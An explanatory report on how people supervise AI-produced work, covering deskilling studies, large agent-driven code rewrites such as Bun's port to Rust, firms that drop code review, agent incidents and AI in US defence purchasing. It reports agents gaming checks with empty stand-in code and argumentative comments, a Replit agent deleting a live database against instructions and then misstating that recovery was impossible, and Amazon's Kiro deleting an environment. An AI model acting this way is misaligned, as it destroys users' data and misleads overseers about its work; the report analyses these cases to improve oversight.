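Yao studied several years of practice by 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for its likely traces, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger traces improved slightly less, and the shortfall was about 6% of the average rating gain. Those with stronger traces who had also reached elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Yao suggests that people who qualify for such contests use AI to practise rather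 than to avoid practising. That is plausible, but the contests may instead attract people who would have improved anyway. Codeforces contests are also unproctored, so AI may have inflated some ratings.

Two randomised experiments in law found gains. In one, Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers access to AI for three months. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that those lawyers then scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without AI. The senior lawyers accounted for this gain. Junior lawyers did not improve on average, but more of them did well and more did badly, which fits the idea that some learned from AI while others let it do the work. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, also describes tasks in which lawyers critique existing drafts. Few other studies have tested tasks so close to supervision.

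The other experiment involved about 100 law students. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early in their work did better later, even without it. Midwest Frontier AI explains that the comparison group used AI only as a final editor. The early users may have learned to reason better, or AI may only have helped them understand the materials for that assignment better.

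Developers who adopt Claude Code start contributing in more programming languages, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). About two thirds of the increase remains when counting only commits that don't credit Claude. The developers may have learned the new languages, or they may be approving code in languages they can't read well, which would be a serious problem for a company that relies on their review.

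### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The main evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others.

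Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its plausible range was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

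But this was a before-and-after comparison, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, as one would expect if that high rate was partly luck.

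The examinations with AI also give a reason for doubt. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% of examinations without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors' own searching had declined so much that AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or the workload had changed.

Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice probably isn't the reason. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill after 28 years. They may have become less attentive, the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favour. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job, and recommended regular periods of work with the AI switched off. The original study didn't measure where the doctors' attention went. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors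 called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

A larger trial has since appeared. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres:

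| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, compared with the estimated 31% in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any effect might then be temporary.

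In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start kept improving. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, so AI may have distracted them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that AI is unlikely to affect the detection of growths as large as these cancers, and that the two groups of patients probably differed.

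Routine AI use may make doctors less careful on days without it, but there is little sign of lasting damage. The effect on software engineers could be different, because these doctors kept doing the whole examination by hand, whereas an engineer who delegates every change may not write code for a year. Nobody seems to have tested whether such engineers become worse at finding bugs. A company could test this by giving similar review exercises, a year apart, to these engineers and to a comparison group that still writes code.

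### The training-pipeline argument

Many people worry less about today's experts than about who will replace them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Juniors learn the skills that supervisors need by executing, meaning by doing the work themselves.
2. AI is taking over the work that juniors used to execute.
3. Nothing else will teach them those skills.
4. **So** there will be too few competent supervisors once today's experts retire.

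Bainbridge made much the same prediction about plant operators in 1983. None of the premises is silly, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Doing the work seems to teach people to check it. In the Trio experiment, the developers who had to fix their own errors did best on debugging. In the web-game experiment, students with better coding skills understood the agent's code better, so those skills still matter when an agent writes the code. But doing the work may not be the only way to learn. The two developers who had AI write their code and then questioned it scored 86%, which is weak evidence but shows that people can learn this way. It is unclear how many years of coding someone needs before they can review well. Some traditional junior tasks, such as copying a standard form from one page to another, probably teach little about judging code.

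AI has clearly taken over much of the execution in software work, and employers are hiring fewer young developers, though how much AI has contributed to this is uncertain. Yao cites Beane's study of robotic surgery, where a similar change left trainees with less to do because the expert at the console controlled the operation. Some trainees found other ways to learn. Junior developers should find this easier than surgeons, because they can write code by hand whenever they like and a failed exercise harms nobody. But employers have to pay for those hours, and a rival can then hire the junior they trained. Companies can preserve this practice by setting time aside for it, but will probably lose it if they judge juniors by output.

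The main reply to the argument is that employers can teach checking directly, instead of waiting for people to learn it through years of doing the work themselves. A trainee can look for faults planted in AI-written work and learn straight away which ones they missed, which is rarely possible in ordinary review. *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, by the patent law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, describes the firm's own training tool, which works this way. Trainees also get the source documents to check the draft against. The firm gives no results, and the piece is partly an advertisement to recruits.

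Exercises like these should work best for faults that someone can describe in advance. Whoever sets the exercise has to know about the January invoices before they can plant an error in the duplicate check, and the engineer learned about them by working in the payment code. Direct teaching could therefore replace much routine execution, but some people would still have to work closely enough with each system to learn its unwritten rules.

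The argument also depends on companies needing as many human supervisors in ten years as they do now. They may need fewer, because AI reviewers are improving quickly. But a company that stops training people because it expects to need fewer supervisors can't easily reverse that decision, since a new recruit takes years to become an experienced engineer.

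## Case reports of agents doing large software jobs

In 2026, two experienced engineers supervised rewrites that each produced about 800,000 lines of code, more than anyone could read closely. Both relied heavily on tests written for the old program and spent much of their time instructing agents and correcting how they worked. Some firms now build new software without human code review, which is riskier because they have no old program to compare it with. In the best-known failures, an agent had permission to do something destructive to a live system, and reading its code more closely wouldn't have helped.

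### Eleven days rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased Claude model for much of the job.

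Supervision started before the agents wrote any code. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, and Sumner read their conclusions. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448.

For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. About 64 agents were running at the busiest times. The project's log shows how uneven the work was:

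| Pacific time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 4 May, 7 am to 4 pm | Agents commit about 758,000 lines of first drafts, none of which work yet |
| 6 May, 12:40 am | About 16,000 compiler errors remain |
| 6 May, 10 to 11 am | Agents make 695 commits, the most in any hour |
| 6 May, 1 to 2 pm | Agents make three commits |
| 11 May, 6:23 am | Windows becomes the last platform to pass all its tests for the first time |
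| 14 May, 12:23 am | All six platforms pass together, and Sumner merges the code later that day |

Sumner blames the slow hours on a disk setting that let a single search freeze the machine for minutes. In the busiest hour, agents committed code about every five seconds, so no person could have approved each change. Sumner monitored the agents while they wrote the code (on the loop) and approved the merge (in the loop).

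For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's work because they shared a folder and ran commands that set aside or erased everyone's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and later divided the agents among four copies of the code. When the goal was to get the code to compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

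Instructions weren't enough to contain some of Bun's tests, which deliberately exhaust a computer's resources. Sumner wrote that these "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### What the checks caught and missed

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, they made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and confirmed before merging that the tests were running. This mattered because an agent told to make tests pass can do so most easily by switching them off.

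The AI reviewers saw each change without the author's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One found a bug in new code that compiled and looked plausible. The code gave a piece of memory to another component to release later, then released it immediately, so the other component would have used the memory after it was released and then released it a second time.

Sumner also compared much of the Rust with the original Zig and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences. This was closer to sampling than to ordinary code review. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading them would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand.

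By 8 July, less than two months after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also registered a file for live reloading. Zig ran the whole line in every version, but Rust left the line out of the version that users received. A reviewer comparing the old and new code side by side can easily miss an error like this because the translation looks faithful.

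Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had put in the code, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The value stayed, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Nineteen errors is a small number for a program this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. But the nineteen include only errors found by July, before the stable release. The new code was already in wide use by then, because Anthropic had put it into Claude Code in June. The developer Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the new code.

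### GitHub's 128 pull requests

GitHub took a slower approach when it rewrote the Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's coding agents. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the rewrite. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

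| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 128 |
| Lead engineer's time | Most of the 11 days | About three weeks |

Each pull request replaced one component, and the team shipped 135 releases during the project (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). The old end-to-end tests ran on the replacement code throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). For the part that coordinates sessions, Toub divided the work among 15 agent sessions, each with its own branch and copy of the code. This avoids the collisions that Sumner's agents had in their shared folder.

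GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other languages. Jovanović also notes that although people reviewed the pull requests, nobody read all 800,000 lines.

The pull requests averaged at least 6,250 lines of new code, about 100 times the recent median at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the three weeks were ordinary working weeks, Toub had less than an hour for each pull request, including the time spent instructing agents. That excludes the time teammates spent reviewing. The human review was therefore probably selective too, even though the work arrived in smaller pieces.

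Replacing one component at a time makes errors easier to trace, because if something breaks after a release, the team can first check the few components it has just replaced. Sumner chose to replace everything at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub accepted that extra work and kept improving its product during the rewrite.

By late August, GitHub (2026) had moved its command-line tool to the new runtime. Running it inside another program, which is the fastest way, was still optional in October. Neither Engineer's Codex nor Downie reports how many errors users found afterwards, so the quality of the two rewrites is hard to compare.

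### How an old program helps

Engineers can use an old program to check whether new code is right, without writing down every rule. They give both versions the same input and investigate any difference in output. When the lead developer of the Ladybird web browser used agents to port its JavaScript engine, the old and new versions had to produce identical output, byte for byte, according to the account that Willison (2026) quotes. The port came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks and hundreds of small prompts. The developer supervised the agents much more closely than Sumner did, on a much smaller program.

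This method tests only the inputs that somebody tries. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss an old program's hidden behaviour, which its tests may not cover either. Matching the old version can also preserve its mistakes. Bun's agents copied a counting error from the Zig code, and the error could be triggered once they lowered the filename limit. An exact port of the payment program would still pay the same invoice twice.

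The old program may also change while the agents copy it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month rewrite can take over two years because the original keeps gaining features that the team has to add to the new version. Bun's port was too quick for this to matter much, and GitHub avoided the problem by replacing the program in place. But an agent-made copy of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was out of date when it was finished. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the curl project, who says that the project merged over 300 commits in the roughly three weeks the agents spent on the conversion.

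*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". It calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system in months. Bun's port was faster than Microsoft's goal, so the pace is possible for a program with excellent tests. But the warning seems right for an old government or banking system with few tests, where some rules exist only in the code and in the memories of people near retirement.

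### Firms that have dropped human code review

StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to a company's systems, went further than either rewrite. In 2025 it set up a small team whose agents write all the code, and it banned people from writing or reviewing that code. The team suggested that an engineer who spends less than $1,000 a day on AI could be automating more.

StrongDM replaced code review with checks on how the software behaves. People describe what a user should be able to do, and the team hides these descriptions from the coding agents, which could otherwise write code just to pass the checks. Another AI model then estimates how often the software would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Okta, so it can run thousands of these trials without disturbing the real services.

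The hidden descriptions are a good safeguard when agents write both the code and its tests. But they would catch the problem with the January invoices only if someone thought to describe a supplier that restarts its numbering. An AI judge may also miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. Security software is a demanding test of this approach because ordinary users may not notice a flaw until an attacker finds it.

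A team at OpenAI made human review optional, and agents did most of the reviewing. Agents also wrote about a million lines of a new internal product in five months, with three engineers at first and seven later. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Automatic checks enforced rules about how the code was organised. Even so, agents copied poor code from one part of the product to another, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up. They later gave much of that work to agents too. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product, so it worked, but colleagues tolerate more faults than paying customers do.

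Newman and colleagues report that critics fault the quality of the code these "software factories" publish. Others argue that a person must remain responsible for the merge, or want people to review only certain concerns. By contrast, some researchers have declared "the end of code review". Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers and concluded that projects still need human review, which is reasonable for important software. For a disposable internal tool, a firm might sensibly accept the bugs an AI reviewer misses. StrongDM and OpenAI have both described their methods in much more detail than their defect rates, so outsiders can't tell how well their replacements for human review work.

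### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered the records with the restore function.

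Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The agent could write to the live database, and only an instruction protected the data. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on easier restoration and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it works even when an agent ignores its instructions.

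Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to its outages. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system at its cloud business the previous December. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, Kiro requests authorisation by default, and the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one region of China.

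Both accounts can be true, because the permissions were too broad and the agent used them to do something drastic. No second person approved the change to the live system, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This would also protect against a careless engineer, so it makes sense whoever was to blame.

In March 2026, the newspaper reported that Amazon had called a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site, and that a briefing note mentioned AI-assisted changes as a factor. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page. Someone should have checked the advice against a current source before acting on it. According to the newspaper, Amazon responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers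 to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This will help only if the senior engineer has time to review the changes properly.

Code review would probably not have prevented the Replit deletion or the Kiro outage, because the agents acted directly on live systems. Sumner's agents also ran destructive commands, but in working copies of the code, so the damage was limited to some lost work.

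### Which cases become public

These cases can't show how often large agent projects succeed, because the people who run the projects choose whether to publish the results. If 200 companies tried a rewrite like Bun's and ten published success stories, readers would see the same ten stories whether 20 attempts had worked or 180. Sumner at first didn't expect the port to work and planned to spend a week finding out. An engineer whose experiment failed after a week might delete it and publish nothing.

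The most detailed accounts come from companies that sell AI coding tools. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, while Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Their figures may still be accurate, and outsiders can inspect Bun's code, but this commercial interest affects which projects the companies write about and how soon. Companies that publish within months of finishing will also miss errors that take longer to surface.

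Lemkin's case became public because he was posting about the project as it happened, and Amazon's because employees talked to a newspaper. When an agent deletes a test database, only the team hears about it. Small errors in AI-written code may be much more common than dramatic deletions, but hardly anyone would write an article about one. Estimating a failure rate would therefore require a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Company-wide records come closer to this because they include unremarkable work, but they contain little information about why any one project went wrong.

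## Government acquisition: audits, cases and proposals

Auditors choose which projects to examine, so their reports are less likely than company case reports to cover only successes. In US audits from 2026, officials described a shortage of people who can write requirements for AI, test it and oversee it. The auditors didn't measure how often officials miss errors in AI-written documents or software. Agencies that automate parts of purchasing have published the hours they saved but apparently no error rates. Most of this evidence comes from the US defence department.

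### How each job changes

Using AI and buying it affect each acquisition job differently.

Army contracting officers used to spend hours assembling some documents by copying from other files. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes AI tools that now write the first drafts, including the justification for buying from one company without open competition. The officer then has to check whether the justification is true. A well-written draft might claim that only one company can do the job when a competitor could too, and an officer who doesn't know the market may miss the error. AI products also need new contract terms. For tools that help with purchasing decisions, *Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026) recommends a clause requiring government approval before the vendor makes a significant change to the model.

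Program managers can use AI to summarise what companies offer, but they still have to decide what the government needs and can afford. Army officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing it will need for years afterwards (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

Engineers help write the technical requirements and judge whether a bid is realistic. Sometimes they have to explain that AI is the wrong tool. O'Hearn and Smith give the example of a program meant to give people access to military doctrine. A different kind of system may work much better than a chatbot, which may seem the obvious choice but could be slow. If a contractor's AI agents wrote the code, government engineers may also end up reviewing code that the contractor's own staff have barely read.

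Testing software that contains AI is quite different from testing software that AI wrote. The payment program will treat a duplicate invoice the same way next year unless someone changes its code or settings. A system built on an AI model can get worse with no change to its code, because the data it receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from, so the tester's job continues after acceptance. O'Hearn and Smith say that detecting this decline takes a monitoring system and human oversight, and correcting it may mean retraining the model, which is harder when the data is classified.

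### Thirteen purchases of AI

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies. It read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. Officials there and at the Department of Commerce described six kinds of problem:

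| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | VA officials struggled to set criteria for judging bids for a system that helps assess benefit claims |
| Vague requirements | Early contracts for Maven, which analyses military imagery, gave officials no way to hold companies to weekly deliverables |
| Difficulty testing | The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to save time, and then couldn't require testing after the award |
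| Missing data rights | FEMA couldn't share a model's damage assessments with state and federal partners |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said that contracts under the usual rules can take two years to award |
| Unclear costs | The Army rejected a licence priced at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or over $500 million a year in total |

The first three problems make supervision harder, because an official can't check a product against a requirement that nobody wrote. Maven's managers responded by adding performance measures to later contracts. They also gave several companies small contracts and tested their products before committing to a larger purchase.

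Vendors sometimes add AI that the buyer didn't request. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, for example, the vendor added a chatbot. In such cases, testers have no agreed standard for deciding whether the AI feature is good enough.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common each problem is. It selected problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed them with all five, so the agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Officials were also explaining their own difficulties, and it is easier to blame a shortage of experts than to admit a bad decision. Still, the findings in the Maven and FEMA cases depend on what the contracts contained, which GAO could read for itself.

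Agencies also weren't recording what they learned. VA retired a tool for detecting suicide risk because it didn't improve enough on existing ones to justify its cost. Staff documented no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model didn't reliably distinguish types of dwelling, but didn't document that either. FEMA then kept the vendor for another year but had retired the system by February 2026. GAO recommended that the four agencies require officials to collect such lessons, and all four agreed.

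### Accepting software that AI wrote

GAO's review covers purchases of AI but not purchases of ordinary software that coding agents wrote. There seems to be no public count of how much of this software governments buy or how often their testers reject it. Coding agents don't always leave a trace in the code, so an agency might not know it had bought such software.

A buyer can reasonably disregard who wrote the code only if good acceptance tests show that the program meets the contract. The contractor's own tests may miss an unwritten rule like the one about January invoices, but the agency's payment clerks probably know it. If they write it into the acceptance tests, the government can catch the error before it takes delivery, when the contractor still has to fix it.

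In a 2025 memorandum on buying AI systems, the White House budget office similarly tells agencies to test with data that the vendor can't see and that closely resembles what the system will handle in use. This advice should suit AI-written software too, since StrongDM hides its checks from its coding agents in a similar way.

Roe and Turnipseed also want contractors to disclose any substantial use of AI in their deliverables, including the tool and its version, and to attest that a person verified every factual claim. Disclosure would help an auditor decide which parts to sample, but it will become less useful if contractors use agents for nearly everything, since nearly every delivery will then carry the same label. The attestation may stay useful longer because it makes someone answerable for the checking.

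Small deliveries should help too. The Software Acquisition Pathway already encourages frequent releases with user feedback, and testers can examine a month's changes more thoroughly than two years' worth. But agents could make each month's changes much larger, so the agency would have to limit the size of each delivery as well as the time between deliveries.

### Automation already in use

The Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) is one of the better documented tools. Before awarding a contract, an officer must determine that the company is "responsible", meaning capable of receiving the contract and not barred from federal work. According to *Innovation through technology*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, the officer sends DORA the company's identification number, and within four minutes the bot returns a document with results copied from two government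 databases.

The Army piloted its DORA bot in November 2019 and deployed it across the service two months later, according to Route Fifty's *How the Army's DORA bot cuts manual work for contracting professionals* (2020). An Army official said at the time that the determination was "still firmly a contracting officer's responsibility". AFARS's *Subpart 5109.1* (2025), part of the Army's purchasing rules, now requires contracting officials to use the bot.

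Accounts differ on how much DORA does. *AI in Contracting* (Jewell, 2026), written by an Army contracting official, classes it as robotic process automation, software that follows fixed steps. AWS says it uses algorithms that "mimic human judgment". If the bot only copies records, the officer can check it by reading them. If it also evaluates them, a mistake in one of its rules could clear the same kind of unsuitable company every time, and the officer would need to know the rules to notice.

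Reports on the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with fuel, food and spare parts, are similarly confusing. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were running there autonomously. Ten months earlier, *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025), by the agency's own writer, also reported nearly 200 automations but described them as robotic process automation. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes staff building bots of this kind for repetitive tasks. Many of the "agentic" bots are probably the same fixed-step programs under a newer name, although the agency may have upgraded some of them. An auditor can read a fixed-step bot's instructions, but an agent may take different steps each time.

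Molinaro writes that some of the automations run all day "without human error". Although a bot won't mistype a part number, it can still apply a wrong rule to every order. The agency processes about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Briefly's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says*, a summary of a news story. At that volume, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce ten wrong orders a day.

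A smaller project began in 2022 at the 39th Contracting Squadron, a US Air Force unit in Turkey. *Streamlined Acquisitions* (Crossman, 2022) announced a two-year contract with a company to try AI-powered workflow software. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published results.

| Tool | Reported result | Who reported it | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency automations | 300,000 hours saved a year | The agency | None found |
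| DORA | One hour's work cut to two minutes | AWS, whose cloud it runs on | None found |
| All Army tools by DORA's developer, Koniag | 687,000 hours and $37 million saved a year | AWS | None found |
| 39th Contracting Squadron software | None found | – | None found |

The Army total is at least plausible. It comes to about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks, for each of the 8,000 or so contracting professionals mentioned in *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward* (McCreary and Stock, 2026). The $37 million works out at $54 an hour, so it is probably staff time converted into money, not a cut in spending. McCreary and Stock, who work in the Army's procurement office, credit its automation team with saving over $30 million a year. Nobody independent seems to have checked either figure, and both AWS and Koniag profit when agencies buy more automation.

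Hours saved also don't show whether the work is still right. If an officer used to notice one unsuitable company in every thousand checks and now approves the bot's document without reading it, the hours saved would increase. The Army could easily test accuracy by running DORA on companies whose status it already knows, including some that it has barred. It could then give officers a few documents with planted mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they catch.

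### AI-written bids and AI-assisted evaluators

Roe and Turnipseed, who work at the research organisation MITRE and at VA, worry about purchases in which both sides use AI. A company's tool writes a bid to match the published criteria, and the agency's tool scores the bid against them. The two tools could largely determine the result before a person exercises any judgment.

Roe and Turnipseed expect several kinds of harm. Officials may be unable to explain a score. A tool trained on past awards may favour companies that resemble past winners, while companies train their own tools on the same winning bids. Bids may then become so alike that unusual and better ideas disappear. Roe and Turnipseed argue for these risks but don't measure them. The earlier test, in which AI models scored AI-written research proposals higher than human-written ones, lends some support.

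US law already puts a person in charge of choosing the winning bidder. Roe and Turnipseed cite the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US purchasing rulebook, which treats this choice as work that only the government can do. Protest decisions, which settle complaints from losing bidders, also require the selecting official to make an independent assessment. The official can use the evaluators' scores but can't simply adopt them, and the same reasoning should apply to an AI's scores. Roe and Turnipseed quote the lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who says an agency with an opaque tool may be able to show what the tool produced but not why that reflects reasoned judgment.

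According to Roe and Turnipseed, no protest or court case had tested such use of AI by April 2026. They cite a rise in protests and filings that rely on AI-generated content, including invented cases and citations. These examples show that people failed to check AI-written legal arguments, but they don't establish how much an evaluator may rely on AI.

### Four tiers and four gates

To keep people in control, Roe and Turnipseed propose sorting each use of AI into one of four tiers:

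| Tier | What AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Draft or find information, but not recommend or decide | Determining whether a company is eligible for a contract |
| 1 | Make a recommendation that a person must approve before use | Drafting the evaluation of a bid |
| 2 | Carry out limited tasks while a person monitors them | Checking whether bids follow the solicitation's instructions |
| 3 | Work with little oversight | Formatting and routing documents |

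Tier 1 corresponds to human-in-the-loop supervision of agents, and Tier 2 to human-on-the-loop supervision. An agency would assign the tier by asking, for example, whether the output affects an award and whether someone could correct an error before it did harm.

Some of the boundaries are debatable. Tier 0 covers decisions about a company's responsibility, so DORA would be acceptable if it only retrieves records, but perhaps not if it evaluates them. Elsewhere, Roe and Turnipseed say only that AI that could influence eligibility needs a human in the loop, which sounds more like Tier 1. The Tier 2 example is also riskier than it looks, because wrongly flagging a formatting error could eliminate a good bid before anyone reads it.

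Each tool would also have to pass four "assurance gates":

1. **Purpose and data.** The agency records what the tool is for, what it mustn't do and where its data came from.
2. **Testing before use.** The agency tries the tool on realistic documents, including bids with hidden instructions meant to manipulate it.
3. **Monitoring in use.** The agency tracks the tool's accuracy and how often people overrule it, and decides in advance when to withdraw it.
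4. **Independent audit.** Someone outside the work periodically reviews the tool's performance, its security and the decisions people made with it.

Roe and Turnipseed say that a tool must satisfy all four gates before use, but monitoring and audit can only happen afterwards. Their useful additions include suspending a tool automatically when its performance drops and retesting every tool on a fixed schedule. They also want an independent auditor, possibly within GAO, because an agency's own oversight board can't be fully independent. For higher-risk systems, they point to the EU's AI Act as a model for requirements on documentation, logging and human oversight.

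The framework is a proposal that nobody has tested. Its most detailed example, which Roe and Turnipseed call "hypothetical", describes VA staff using AI to analyse more than 75 company responses of about 50 pages each. In the example, the work takes two to three weeks instead of 8–12, and the AI's extracts agree with the originals over 95% of the time, but these numbers aren't measurements. The framework also relies on a 2024 White House memorandum that, as GAO notes, the president rescinded in January 2025. This is a less serious problem, because the replacement guidance also calls for testing and monitoring.

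### Would the approval step catch errors?

A Tier 1 approval probably wouldn't catch enough errors by itself. In the experiments on AI decisions, many professionals followed bad advice even though they were free to reject it. An evaluator with many long bids to read has a strong incentive to accept a draft that looks sensible.

Roe and Turnipseed recognise this danger and propose some safeguards. The tool would link each statement to a page in the bid, and evaluators would judge it against short written descriptions of good evidence. They would also record whether they accepted, changed or rejected the draft. The links should work fairly well against false statements, because an evaluator can check whether the page supports the claim.

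Checking an AI summary against the pages it links to works much less well for catching omissions. Suppose a bid promises round-the-clock support on page 40 but excludes weekends on page 212. The AI reports the promise and links to page 40. The evaluator follows the link, finds the promise and approves the summary. Every record would look correct, but the agency would have misunderstood the offer.

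Checking a sample has a similar limit. In the hypothetical VA case, staff compare about 20% of the AI's extracts with the originals. If the AI had extracted 1,500 facts and 5% were wrong, a typical sample would contain 15 of the 75 errors and miss the other 60. Finding and fixing whatever caused the 15 might remove many of the others, but checking only what the AI extracted wouldn't reveal a missing weekend clause.

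Requiring more signatures may not help much either, because five evaluators and the selecting official can all miss the same clause if they all read the same summary. The official would then have approved the award personally without exercising much independent judgment.

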